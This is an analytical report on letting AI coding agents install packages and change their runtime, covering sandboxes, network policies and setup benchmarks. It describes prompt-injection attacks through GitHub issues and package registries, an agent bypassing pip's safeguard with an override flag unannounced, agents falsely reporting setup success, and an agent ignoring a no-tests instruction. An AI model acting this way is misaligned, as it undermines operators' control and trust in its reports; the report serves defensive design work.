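# Should an AI agent be allowed to change its own runtime and install packages from public registries?

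## What an agent's runtime is, and what happens when it installs a package

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, running a command, reading the result and repeating until the task is done. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run programs this way. An agent's runtime is the environment in which its commands run, including the operating system, files, installed software, settings and any network access. Most programs also rely on packages, which are bundles of code published for other programs to use. Programmers get them mostly from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), where almost anyone can publish a package and anyone can download one.

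Suppose a developer tells an agent to run a project's tests, and Python stops at the first file because the library pandas is missing. The agent could report the failure and stop. It could write a crude substitute for the parts of pandas that the tests use, but the test results would then mean little. Or it could type `pip install pandas` and probably have the tests running within a minute. The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent, decides whether that command will work, and usually has to decide before knowing which package the agent will need. The decision is hard because the command can affect several parts of the runtime and starts a series of steps that different parties control.

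### The layers an agent might change

Editing the project's files is the agent's job, so every operator allows some of it. But this layer has risks too, because a project directory also holds build scripts and Git hooks. Git hooks are small programs that the version-control tool Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before each commit. Docker's *Default security posture*, which documents a sandbox product for agents, lists Git hooks among the files the agent can rewrite. OpenAI's Codex treats the `.git` folder as read-only even where the rest of the directory is writable.

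Installed packages form the next layer. The one after it is system settings, which covers software for the whole machine, environment variables, startup files and the address packages come from. The two layers are not clearly separated, because package managers, the programs that find, download and install packages, can change either one. For example, pip normally adds to a folder of Python libraries, while apt, which installs system software on Debian and Ubuntu, works with full administrator rights.

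The harness is the program that passes the model's commands to the runtime and enforces permissions, such as a rule that a person must confirm every `npm install`. Because the harness enforces the rule, it does not depend on the model's cooperation. In Anthropic's Claude Code, text in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. The sandbox's network policy is a separate layer that applies to every program in the sandbox, not only to the commands the harness inspects. University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* describes two routes to the same files, one through the agent's built-in file tools and one through the shell and the programs it launches, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. For example, a rule about the file-reading tool may not stop an npm script from opening the same file. Anthropic says that the limits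 the operating system enforces in Claude Code's sandbox do apply to npm.

The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are also a layer, but installing a package does not change them, so they fall outside this report's question.

The separation between layers depends on the design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness, the session log and the code execution environment in a single container. Code written by the model ran alongside the access tokens, so an attacker could get the tokens by persuading the model to read its own environment. Anthropic later moved the harness and the tokens out of the container, which the harness now calls like any other tool. In the older design, letting an agent install packages amounts to letting strangers' code run next to the harness. Much the same is true of an agent that runs directly on a developer's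 laptop without a sandbox.

### One install, step by step

To install a package, the agent first chooses a name, which it may take from an error message, the project's list of requirements, a web page or what the model remembers of similar code. These sources can mislead it. For example, Python code that says `import yaml` needs a package called PyYAML. pip can't check whether the agent chose the right name. With npx, a companion to npm that fetches and runs a tool in one step, a wrong name can cause the wrong package to run immediately. OpenTelemetry's *Supply-chain security*, the policy of an open-source monitoring project, notes that npx executes whichever package holds the name if the local copy is missing or stale.

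The package manager then works out what else to install. A dependency is a package that another package or project needs, and a transitive dependency is one that a dependency needs in turn. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip, explains in *pip install* that pip chooses the newest version that fits the stated constraints. In its example, `quux` needs `foo`, `foo` needs `bar`, and `bar` needs `baz`, so a user who asks only for `quux` gets four packages, installed dependencies first. Once the agent has chosen the first package, package authors therefore control much of what else is installed, because they declare what their code requires and decide when to publish new versions. This means a malicious release can be installed without any change to the project, and OpenTelemetry lists agent sessions among the places where installs run with no human watching.

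A lockfile removes most of that discretion. It records the exact version of every package a project uses, and usually its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. It helps only if the install command enforces it. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) criticizes `npm install` for rewriting a lockfile that no longer matches the project's list of dependencies, whereas `npm ci` stops with an error. pip has a strict mode that, according to PyPA's *Secure installs*, rejects any package, including transitive dependencies, for which the requirements file has no hash. The hashes that PyPI sends with its files don't count, because they come from the same remote source and so can't protect against tampering there.

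Next, the package manager downloads the files from the registry or another source the operator has configured, if the network policy allows it. Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is already built, so pip only has to unpack it. A source archive has to be built first, and the build can run arbitrary code from the package. If the user gives pip a source archive directly, pip runs the project's build code just to learn the package's name and version, so outside code can run before pip has installed anything. Wheels don't normally run code during installation, but *Install script allowlists* (2026), a survey of package managers, records a flaw, since fixed, that let a malicious wheel overwrite parts of pip and run code at the end of the install.

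npm packages can carry install scripts, code that a package runs on the machine during its own installation. npm calls them `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. For years npm ran them automatically for every dependency, however deep. Version 12, out in July 2026, reversed the default. Under the rules in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) (GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs npm), a dependency's scripts and automatic native builds stay off unless the project approves them, and npm no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or plain web addresses without permission. The Git change closed a hole through which a dependency's configuration file could swap in a different Git program even when the user had turned scripts off.

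However, npm stores the approvals in `package.json`, a project file, and has a single command that approves all pending scripts. The safeguard assumes that a developer decides what to approve, but an agent with ordinary write access can approve the scripts itself unless the operator guards both the file and the command.

Other package managers differ again, as the survey shows.

| Package manager | When a package's own code can first run | What can hold it back at that point |
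|---|---|---|
| pip, source archive | During the build, or earlier when pip reads the metadata | An option that refuses source archives |
| pip, wheel | Normally at the next Python start or import | Little, once pip has installed it |
| npm 12 | When a program loads the package, or at install if the project has approved its scripts | The approval list, for install scripts only |
| apt | During the install, with full administrator rights | No switch for single packages; trust rests on the signed archive |
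| Cargo (Rust) | When the project compiles | No switch for a dependency's build script |
| Go modules | When someone runs the program or its tests | Go has no install-time code to hold back |

The last step is import, when a program loads the package and the package's code runs with that program's rights. In Python, a package's code can also run without an import. Python's *site* documents startup files that a package can leave in the library folder and that Python executes every time it starts. Python is phasing out the older form of these files, but version 3.15 adds a replacement that also runs code at startup.

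*npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?*, from NodeSource, a company that sells services around JavaScript, argues that install scripts were only one point at which package code could run. The argument is stronger for an agent, which installs pandas in order to import it, typically in its next command. Blocking install scripts then delays the outside code by seconds, though it still helps with transitive dependencies that nothing ever loads. Inspecting the package between install and import is not always enough. A reader can check a wheel that holds only Python code, but *Python packaging* points out that nobody can verify from a wheel that a compiled library matches the source beside it.

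### Controls around the runtime

A sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine meant to limit what code inside it can reach. In Docker's version, the agent can use administrator rights and install any software. Deleting the sandbox removes everything installed in it, but changes to a project directory shared with the host machine remain.

Operators usually limit the network too. A network allowlist is a list of the hosts that a sandbox may contact. If the list contains only `api.example.com`, a program inside the sandbox can call only that service. A default-deny setting blocks everything the operator has not explicitly allowed. In the limited mode that Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes, an empty list blocks all hosts, and a program that tries to reach one over the web gets an error naming the host, which the agent can report. Besides keeping out bad packages, network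 limits can keep code and secrets from leaving the sandbox, which is GitHub's reason for putting a firewall around its Copilot agent.

A package mirror is a server, run by the operator, that fetches or stores packages so that the sandbox doesn't have to contact the public registry. The command `pip install --index-url http://my.package.repo/simple/ SomePackage` makes pip use such a server instead of PyPI. A similar option, `--extra-index-url`, makes pip search both the server and PyPI and take the best version it finds. An attacker can then publish a package on PyPI with the same name as a company's private package and get pip to choose it. PyPA calls this use of the option unsafe.

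In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The issue includes an instruction to run a command that supposedly reproduces a bug but actually posts the project's latest commit to an outside server. OpenAI also mentions that such instructions can appear in a dependency's README, so a package can carry an attack in its documentation as well as in its code.

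### Installing, reaching and publishing

People often run together three permissions: to install a package, to reach a registry's host, and to publish to a registry.

An agent can install packages without contacting a registry, because pip can install from a local folder that the operator filled in advance. Access to a host allows more than installing, since any program in the sandbox can then send requests to that host. Allowlists also tend to group hosts together. In Anthropic's hosted sandboxes, the setting that opens PyPI and npm also opens GitHub and several other code hosts. OpenAI lets operators restrict Codex to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which are meant for reading. This limits what programs can do with network access, but Anthropic warns that on some sites even a request that only fetches a URL can change data.

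Publishing a package normally requires an account and a credential. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, an old security notice, explains that if the credential was accessible, a malicious package could run a script when installed that published the malicious code in new packages and in others the user owned. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces a partial remedy. From around January 2027, npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication will only be able to stage a release, which a human must then approve.

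Allowing `registry.npmjs.org` so that an agent can install packages may also allow it to upload them, unless something filters the requests. *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, describes an injected instruction that tells the agent to publish private data in a package the attacker can read. Keeping the operator's own tokens out of the sandbox is sensible but may not prevent this, because anyone with a free account can publish to npm, and the attacker could presumably supply a token along with the instruction.

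### Four positions

Four answers to the operator's question are in circulation:

1. Let the agent install whatever it wants inside a disposable machine, and rely on the sandbox to contain any damage.
2. Install everything before the agent starts, and have it work with what is there.
3. Let the agent install for itself, over a network policy that opens the package registries and little else.
4. Let the agent ask for a package, and have a person, a fixed rule or another program decide.

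Operators can combine these. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes using both a sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask for permission.

The positions differ on three points. The first is how dangerous the packages are, since reviewing every install isn't worth the effort if bad packages are rare and the sandbox holds little worth stealing. The second is what agents have done with access to a package registry, including things their operators didn't have in mind when they granted it. The third is when changing the environment becomes changing the agent's own limits. The approval list in `package.json` already blurs that line.

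## The case for letting agents install what they need

People who favour free installation argue first that nobody can write a complete list of permitted software in advance. An agent that works on only one project may need the same forty packages every day, but an operator whose agents work for many customers hasn't seen most of the repositories they will open. *Agent runtime installs*, an audit by a small operator running two coding agents in 2026, found that a planned network policy blocking npm would break every task on a repository with a `package.json` file, because the agents install a project's dependencies before they run its tests. The operator had already put about twenty common tools into the agents' image (the saved copy from which each new machine starts), but adding every project's dependencies wasn't feasible because "every customer repo is different".

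An agent tends to learn what a project needs by trying to install it, because reading the repository often isn't enough. Some projects have no file listing what they need, or an incomplete one, so whoever sets them up has to infer it from the documentation and folder structure, as *RAT* (2026) explains. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) tested SetupAgent, a program that uses a language model to work out a repository's install and test commands. It produced a working environment for 44 of 154 repositories when it could run its commands, read the errors and try again, but for only 11 when it couldn't. *EnvBench* (2025) also found that language models commonly write faulty setup scripts when they get no feedback from errors. These results count against package lists written without trying the installation, but an operator could still do the trial and error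 once, before the agent starts its real task, and keep the result.

A coding agent that can't install a missing library usually can't run the project's tests, and without them it can only guess whether its change works.

Finally, supporters argue that a list of permitted software is the wrong way to limit damage, because a package on the list can turn malicious with its next release. Running the agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and that the operator deletes afterwards, limits the harm from any package, including one that nobody suspected. It also limits the harm from the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. Docker (2026) argued in March that guardrails matter only when something outside the agent enforces them.

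*Sandboxing for YOLO Safety* (2026), a developer's blog post, claims that running coding agents with permission prompts switched off ("YOLO mode") has become normal, because writing good permission rules is tedious and approving each command removes the benefit of leaving an agent to work. The claim rests on the developer's impression rather than a count. If it is roughly right, many operators have already stopped reviewing installs, and their main remaining protection is the environment the agent runs in.

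### Docker's sandboxes

Docker offers sandboxes in which an agent can install whatever it likes. The agent runs as an ordinary user but can get administrator rights with the `sudo` command. Each sandbox is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel (the core of the operating system). An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. To escape a virtual machine, code would have to break through the hypervisor, the layer that keeps virtual machines apart, which is generally harder.

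Many projects need more than packages. A web application's tests may start a database in one container and a message queue in another, which requires a Docker engine, the program that builds and runs containers. Giving the agent the host's engine would defeat the isolation, because a program that controls the engine can start a container with the host's files attached. Docker therefore runs a complete engine inside each virtual machine. Images the agent downloads stay in the sandbox, and its commands don't affect the host's containers.

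The user can loosen the network rules, but Docker blocks some things whatever the policy:

- the host's files, apart from folders the user has shared and a store of reusable agent instructions, which is read-only by default
- the host's own Docker engine
- direct network traffic from one sandbox to another
- direct outside connections over ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`

An agent can install packages freely without an open network. Docker's *Policies* describes three starting policies. "Open" allows all outgoing traffic. "Balanced" blocks traffic by default but allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. "Locked Down" blocks even the model provider, so the agent can't work until the user adds rules. Under Balanced, an agent can install almost anything on the public registries without asking, so it loses little by not having an open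 network.

When Docker (2026) launched the current version in January, it told users that the host machine "remains untouched" if an agent installs packages, changes settings or deletes files. That claim is too strong for sandboxes that share a project folder directly with the host. A stricter mode makes a private copy of the repository inside the virtual machine and gives the agent only read access to the original. Calling the sandboxes "disposable" can also mislead, because installed packages survive a stop and restart.

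### Open by default, and "on the fly"

Vercel, a web-hosting company, gives its sandboxes unrestricted access to the public internet by default. Its *Sandbox firewall*, last updated in February 2026, explains that this is so they can install packages and download dependencies. In this mode, Vercel relies on the sandbox for security. Customers who want more security can block all outgoing traffic, including the lookups that turn host names into addresses, or write their own allowlist. Anthropic's hosted environments also have an unrestricted mode.

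Some customers ask for this freedom. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Clay, whose agent builds and tests sales and marketing workflows, praises being able to "install packages on the fly". This is a testimonial in a product announcement, and it is unclear whether the agent or Clay's engineers do the installing. Still, it fits the argument about lists. Clay wanted its agent to act more flexibly than a fixed set of tools would allow, and a fixed set of packages would presumably have restricted it in the same way.

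The small operator behind the audit also accepted that nobody can list every package, but it refused to give agents administrator rights. It still let them install project packages through npm and pip, limited network access to a short list of hosts, and kept blocking `sudo` and apt. An agent that lacks a system tool has to propose a change to the image.

### An override flag, read two ways

Collabnix's *Network Policy*, part of a workshop on Docker's sandboxes, shows an agent using this freedom. The user asks it to install httpx, a Python library for web requests, and report the version. The agent runs `python3 -m pip install httpx`, which fails with the error `externally-managed-environment`. It then reruns the command with the flag `--break-system-packages`, installs httpx 0.28.1, and reports the version. Collabnix comments that the agent "self-corrected" and that the user's Mac was untouched.

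The refusal comes from a safeguard that Thomas, Klose and colleagues (2021) proposed in *PEP 668*, a design document for the Python language. On many Linux systems, the operating system's tools and the user's programs share one copy of Python. If the user installs a newer, incompatible version of a library that those tools depend on, the tools can stop working. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Fedora, where a `pip install` could break dnf, the program the user would need for repairs.

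Under the proposal, the makers of an operating system place a marker file named `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED` beside Python's standard library. If pip finds the marker and is running outside a virtual environment (a separate folder of libraries for one project), it stops with an error before installing anything. The sample error message includes instructions to install the system's own version of the library with apt or to create a virtual environment. The proposal also requires a way to override the check, with a name that should "carry some connotation that its use is risky".

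Someone who favours free installation would say the agent behaved competently, because the safeguard protects an operating system that somebody has to keep working, and nobody has to keep this one working. Thomas and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They write that the risk is lower in a container that runs a single application, since the user can rebuild it. They also say that the check is not a security boundary and that an attempt to install despite the marker is not a security incident. People use the flag in containers too. One participant in the *PEP 668* discussion on Python's forum preferred it to deleting the marker file, because later readers of the build file can see what happened.

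A critic would point out that the agent responded to a refusal by using an override flag whose name is a warning, although two safer routes were available and a virtual environment would have taken only one more command. In the workshop's transcript, the agent neither asked first nor mentioned the flag afterwards. Even in containers, Thomas and colleagues advise using virtual environments and recommend that official images keep the marker, because the application may call system commands written in Python. The critic's larger worry is that an agent in the habit of adding an override flag whenever a command fails may do the same on a developer's laptop, or to bypass a check that really is a security boundary.

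Both sides can agree that the httpx install did no harm and still disagree about whether it is evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere, which one example can't settle. In the agent's defence, operators send mixed signals about which refusals they intend. The audit found that the operator's standing instructions told agents that they had `sudo` access and should install missing tools with apt, while the operator's own guard blocked both `sudo` and apt.

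In Collabnix's next example, the user adds a rule denying `pypi.org` and asks for another library, `requests`. The agent tries pip, then pip with the override flag, then contacts PyPI directly with the download tool curl, and fails each time. Collabnix concludes that a smarter agent cannot bypass a network deny rule. That is true of `pypi.org`, but the agent could probably still have installed the library with `apt install python3-requests`. The sandbox's default rules still allowed the Ubuntu and Debian package servers, which both carry it. The agent didn't try this route, although the safeguard's sample message recommends it.

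### How well agents set up software

Benchmarks of environment setup are better evidence for the value of free installation than the figure Docker cites in its case for autonomy. Docker claims that developers who use agents merge about 60% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but this compares them with developers who don't use agents, so it can't show whether free installation helps.

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tests agents on 93 tasks that each start from a bare Linux sandbox. The agent has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, initialise databases or configure background services, and a fixed command then checks the result. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository setup tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the local database tasks. Some runs left out development tools, and some followed requirements that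 nobody had set. Others made changes that didn't persist, so a person who took over could not rely on them. Compared with an efficient human's work, 38% to 89% of the agents' actions were unnecessary.

*EnvBench* is larger, with 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin. It leaves out projects that a simple fixed script can set up, so its results reflect difficult cases and don't show how likely an agent is to succeed on an average project. Repo2Run, a system that builds test environments for Python projects, has its own benchmark, and *BootstrapAgent* (2026) uses a version of it with 122 repositories.

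The most demanding test is *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which has 51 tasks drawn from research papers published between 2008 and 2025. For each task, the agent was given the paper, its code and a fresh Linux machine, and had 10 to 60 minutes to get the code working. A hidden program then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments. The researchers first built every setup themselves to confirm it was possible. Twenty-two tasks needed a graphics processor, on machines without the necessary drivers, and five needed a custom Linux kernel. These tasks support the case for administrator rights, because pip alone can't install a driver or build a kernel.

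With every model running in OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex passed the most tasks, at 51.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 47.1% and Gemini-3.1-Pro passed 27.5%, while Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini passed only 11.8% and 7.8%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

The causes of failure matter more for the operator's decision than the scores. General checks for crashes, missing dependencies and compilation errors caught 45% of the 181 failed runs. The rest failed only when the hidden program ran the paper's experiment. In 102 of the failures, the agent itself had decided it was finished, and in 60 of those it reported success. In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex installed a library for fine-tuning language models, tested it on a toy model, wrote that the setup had succeeded and stopped. The paper's experiment then crashed because the `huggingface_hub` package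 was missing.

Results like this make weaker benchmarks hard to interpret. For example, *EnvAgent* (2026) presents another benchmark called EnvBench, which has 54 repositories and checks files, dependencies and selected commands without requiring the whole application to run. Some environments that pass these checks might well fail the kind of test that Wang and colleagues used.

Retrying more doesn't seem to help either. After a failed command, agents in successful runs more often read the logs or changed their approach (53% of the time, against 36% in failed runs), while those in failed runs more often waited or repeated themselves. Each repeated attempt can also install packages the project doesn't need. Safe packages do no harm on a disposable machine, but every extra package adds to the chance of running malicious code.

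### Does being able to install help with the actual task?

The setup benchmarks measure how well agents install software, but not how much being able to install it improves their other work. No known experiment gives agents the same tasks with and without permission to install. The closest is in *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and it counts against letting agents install what they need.

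In one study, three coding agents tried to fix 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from GitHub projects. Half came from its Lite set and half from its Verified set. In one condition, the project's dependencies were missing and the agent was told in its prompt not to run tests. In another, the agent could run anything. A bug counted as fixed if the agent's code passed SWE-bench's official tests.

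| Agent and model | Bug set | Fixed without dependencies or test runs | Fixed with unrestricted execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

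For the two commercial agents, the average gap was 1.25 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes, and so a measure of cost) when it didn't run code, and took about half the time. This seems to be because the agents usually found the right file by reading and often finished in a single edit. Their own tests were also unreliable. Among the bugs that Claude Code failed to fix with unrestricted execution, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of the cases where it ran any, compared with 100% for Codex. This weakens the claim that an agent needs to install software to check its work, since the tests caught few of the mistakes.

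Although the study's prompt forbade tests, Claude Code attempted about 0.8 test runs per bug, and most of them got far enough to produce output. This side result helps the supporters because the prompt instruction was evidently not a reliable limit, which is what Docker says about guardrails. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands in the harness instead, Claude Code fixed 63 of the 100 Verified bugs, compared with 67 when unrestricted.

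I would be wrong to read the result as showing that installation is useless.

Lin and colleagues compared agents that could run code with agents that couldn't, but SWE-bench had already prepared the environment, so the unrestricted agents rarely had to install anything. Each comparison used 100 bugs, so a real loss of a few points could go unnoticed, and only one of the six comparisons met the formal test for equivalence. The bugs come from well-known Python projects such as Django, and the researchers say running code may matter more for performance work and security flaws. On a *DeployBench* task, an agent that couldn't install anything would almost certainly fail. Letting agents install packages freely may therefore add almost no benefit for a small fix in a well-known library, but it is essential for getting an unfamiliar system to run.

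Even when an agent must install packages, it may need to do so only once. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a setup agent that works in blocks, saves a checkpoint after each block that passes its checks, and then replays the whole sequence from a clean environment so that others can reproduce the setup. *BootstrapAgent* similarly saves what an agent has discovered about a repository for later use. An operator could give a setup agent wide freedom on an empty machine and give the agent that does the daily work much less.

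### What the virtual machine doesn't protect

The main objection to the disposable machine is that it protects the host but not the data and credentials inside the sandbox. A malicious package runs with the agent's permissions, so before the machine is deleted it can read the source code and any customer records or access keys there, and send them to any destination the network policy allows.

Supporters reply that the operator should keep such things out. This is practical for credentials. A Docker sandbox has none unless the user supplies them, and when the user does, a proxy on the host adds the key to outgoing requests. According to Docker, the key never enters the virtual machine, so neither the agent nor a package can read it. Vercel's firewall does the same for requests leaving its sandboxes. This prevents an attacker from stealing a key and using it later. It presumably doesn't prevent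 a malicious package from sending its own requests through the proxy while the sandbox is running, so the operator still has to limit what each key can do.

Data is harder to keep from the agent, which usually needs it. If the user shares a project folder directly, the agent can read everything in it, including hidden files, and developers often keep passwords in a hidden file called `.env`. The mode that works on a private copy protects the original from changes but still lets the agent read it. The network rules can still let stolen data out. Docker warns that allowing `github.com` gives access to any content there, including other users' uploads, and advises users to allow only domains they trust with their data. Yet the default rules that Collabnix lists allow GitHub and the Amazon and Microsoft clouds, where an attacker can easily open an account to receive stolen files.

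Some operators use the sandbox specifically to work with sensitive data. Anthropic's announcement mentions Rogo, which is building an analyst agent for financial institutions that handles their proprietary data in Vercel's sandboxes. For this kind of work, Vercel suggests installing the packages and downloading the data with the network open, then closing it before any untrusted code runs. But installing a package can itself run untrusted code, as with a Python source archive, so the private data should arrive only after the network has closed. If the agent then needs another package, someone has to reopen the network with the data already inside.

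## The case for fixing the environment before the agent starts

To fix the environment in advance, an operator runs a script that installs the project's packages from the public registries, then closes the network before the model starts work. The operator hopes never to have to reopen it. The packages are still code written by strangers, but the model doesn't choose which ones to install.

The best argument for fixing the environment before the agent starts is that, with the network closed, `pip install` fails even if someone tricks the agent into running it. Vaughan (2026), an article on defending Codex, summarises IssueTrojanBench, in which researchers tried 696 malicious items on six coding agents. When a GitHub issue directed the agent to install a malicious PyPI package, the attack succeeded in 96.6% of cases. That figure is second-hand, and OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system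 card* (2025) reports a far better result for codex-1, the model behind the first cloud version of Codex, which ignored injected instructions 98% of the time. But OpenAI's attacks included orders to abandon the task or to output "HACKED!", which have nothing to do with the work. A request to install a benchmarking package before fixing a bug looks like part of the job, so training may help less against it.

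Closing the network also makes data harder to steal. A malicious package installed during setup can still read the files in the sandbox while the agent works, but it can't send them to an outside server.

The last argument is reproducibility. If every run starts from the same saved image, the software is the same each time, so a difference in results probably comes from the agent. Benchmark designers care a great deal about this. The instructions for preparing tasks in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) require everything to be in the image before the agent starts, because the agent's container may be offline. That includes the build tools' download caches and a setting that stops Go's tools from trying to fetch a different version of themselves.

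Letting an agent install packages freely can also produce reproducible results, but it takes more work. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gives the agent administrator rights and a network connection and tells it to install what it needs. Grading then happens in a fresh container without the agent's installs and possibly without a network, so the agent has to write its installation steps into the test script. Grading in a fresh container checks whether others can repeat the result, but it doesn't protect anything while the agent is working.

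### Two phases in Codex cloud

Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes its "two-phase runtime model". According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, in the setup phase Codex creates a container, copies in the repository and runs a setup script with full internet access. Only setup scripts can use secrets, such as a password for a private package server, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. In the agent phase, the model edits files and runs commands in a loop, with internet access off unless the operator has turned it on.

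OpenAI gave several reasons for cutting Codex's internet connection. It keeps a user from turning Codex on other people's systems, for example to flood a website with requests. It rules out some of the model's own mistakes, such as deleting data from a remote database. It also keeps the model away from malicious web pages, and if a prompt injection gets through by another route, the model can't send the user's code anywhere. OpenAI has since added malware, vulnerable code and content under restrictive licences to its list of risks.

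OpenAI gives the example of a malicious GitHub issue containing a script that posts the latest commit to an outside server. With internet access off, as it is by default, Codex may still run the script, but the upload fails.

When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025, operators couldn't give it internet access. OpenAI added the option on 3 June. In *Codex agent internet access* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as warning of "complex tradeoffs". Willison thought the off-by-default setting and the optional allowlist looked sensible.

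A year later, in June 2026, OpenAI's documentation still had network access off by default in Codex cloud. Its newer Agents API, which lets developers run agents from their own applications, also has a preparation step, in which the developer can list packages and setup commands. If a setup command fails, the agent doesn't start. But once the agent is running, the sandbox can contact any host unless the developer restricts it, even though OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises allowing outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. A developer who moves from Codex cloud to the Agents API and assumes the same default would leave the network open.

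### One task through both phases

Suppose a company has a Python program that reports monthly sales, and a developer asks Codex to add an export to Excel. The setup script installs everything in the project's `requirements.txt`, including pandas and a test runner, and then network access ends. The agent writes the export with pandas and runs a test, which fails because pandas needs another library, such as openpyxl, to write Excel files and doesn't install one by default. The project never needed openpyxl, so it isn't in `requirements.txt`.

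The agent runs `pip install openpyxl`. pip can't reach PyPI, retries a few times, and then reports no matching distribution. An agent could wrongly conclude that the package doesn't exist.

The agent now has several ways to continue, most of them bad. It could export to CSV, which pandas can do without openpyxl, but the developer didn't ask for CSV. It could write its own Excel writer, which the company would then have to maintain. It could put a dummy openpyxl in the test, so the test passes without producing a usable file. The best response is to add openpyxl to `requirements.txt`, leave the export untested, and tell the developer it is untested.

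The developer reads the change, pushes it and starts a second task on that branch. If Codex has kept the container from the first task, it runs a maintenance script, which the operator can supply to update dependencies. The script runs before Codex applies the agent's network settings, so it can fetch openpyxl. Codex then cuts off network access again, and the agent runs its test. The developer had to start a second task and spend a few minutes on the missing library, but the model never had network access.

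An agent that can't install packages can still add a package's name to the file that the next setup installs from, such as `requirements.txt`. An attacker could ask it to do that. The protection then depends on whoever reviews the change, and a plausible extra line is easy to miss.

### Saved environments and networks that close partway

Running the whole setup for every task can be slow. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user with an Elixir project reports that setup often takes 13 minutes or longer, so a change of a few lines takes 15. Runloop, which rents out sandboxes, says that installing on every run fails whenever the sandbox can't reach npm, and advises customers to save the software in an image instead.

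OpenAI caches a Codex container for up to 12 hours. In Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, a setup script runs with administrator rights before Claude Code launches. Anthropic then saves a snapshot of the disk, and later sessions start from that snapshot. Anthropic rebuilds it after about seven days, or sooner if the operator changes the script or the allowed hosts. Claude can also install packages during a session, but they don't carry over to other sessions.

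Unlike Codex, Anthropic's version uses a single network setting for both the setup script and the session, so if the operator selects no network access, the installs in the setup script fail too. To get the Codex arrangement, the operator would have to close the network by hand after each session starts.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, prepares environments called Builds in the background. It starts from a base image, copies in the repositories, runs an install script and saves the disk. New agents start from the latest successful Build. If a branch needs different packages, the agent can run the install script again, so the environment isn't strictly fixed. Cursor also recommends letting an agent do the initial setup, and *SkillForgeBench* has a model write its setup scripts. In these cases a model helps choose the software, but before any user's task, or any malicious issue attached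 to it, has arrived.

Vercel lets the operator close the network on a machine that is already running. Without this, as Vercel explains, the operator would have to leave internet access on for the entire run or spread the work over several sandboxes. Vercel's example goes through four stages:

1. With the network open, the operator's program installs npm packages and downloads the input data.
2. It restricts the network to the service that provides the AI model, and the agent runs.
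3. It allows a single storage location and uploads the results.
4. It blocks all outgoing traffic.

Tuttle (2026) argues for controls of this kind in Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, and says the firewall runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't change it. E2B offers a similar command, documented in *Update sandbox network*.

Vercel warns that if no session is running, an update only saves the new network policy for later, so the operator should confirm that the network has closed before starting the agent. Reopening the network for the upload is also risky, because a program that the agent or a package left running could also use the connection. The operator could avoid this by stopping every other process first.

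### Setup runs strangers' code too

A malicious install script does its damage during setup, when no model needs to be running. In Codex cloud, that is also when the container has full internet access and holds the operator's secrets. Removing the secrets before the agent starts keeps them from the model, but a package that ran during setup may already have copied them and sent them out. Setup therefore protects the operator from prompt injection but is also the phase most exposed to a poisoned package. On OpenAI's business plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache, so one bad install could reach all their tasks until Codex rebuilds the cache.

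The software that sets up the environment can also have flaws. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* describes one found by the security company BeyondTrust. Attackers could hide a command in a Git branch name, and it ran while Codex was preparing the environment.

A package installed during setup can also affect the agent phase. It could add commands to `~/.bashrc`, a startup file that OpenAI recommends for passing variables from setup to the agent. It could carry hidden instructions in its README or alter the project's files. The agent's changes leave the sandbox as a pull request even when the network is closed, so a backdoor or a stolen password could leave with them.

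Supporters can reply that setup is easier to secure than an agent's session. The operator knows which commands will run, can install exact versions from a lockfile with hashes to keep out a new malicious release, and can limit the secrets available during setup to a password that only allows package downloads. These measures work, but the operator has to choose them. OpenAI's sample setup script runs `pip install pyright` without a version number, which fetches the newest release. The same script can produce different environments a week apart, so running setup first doesn't by itself make the results reproducible.

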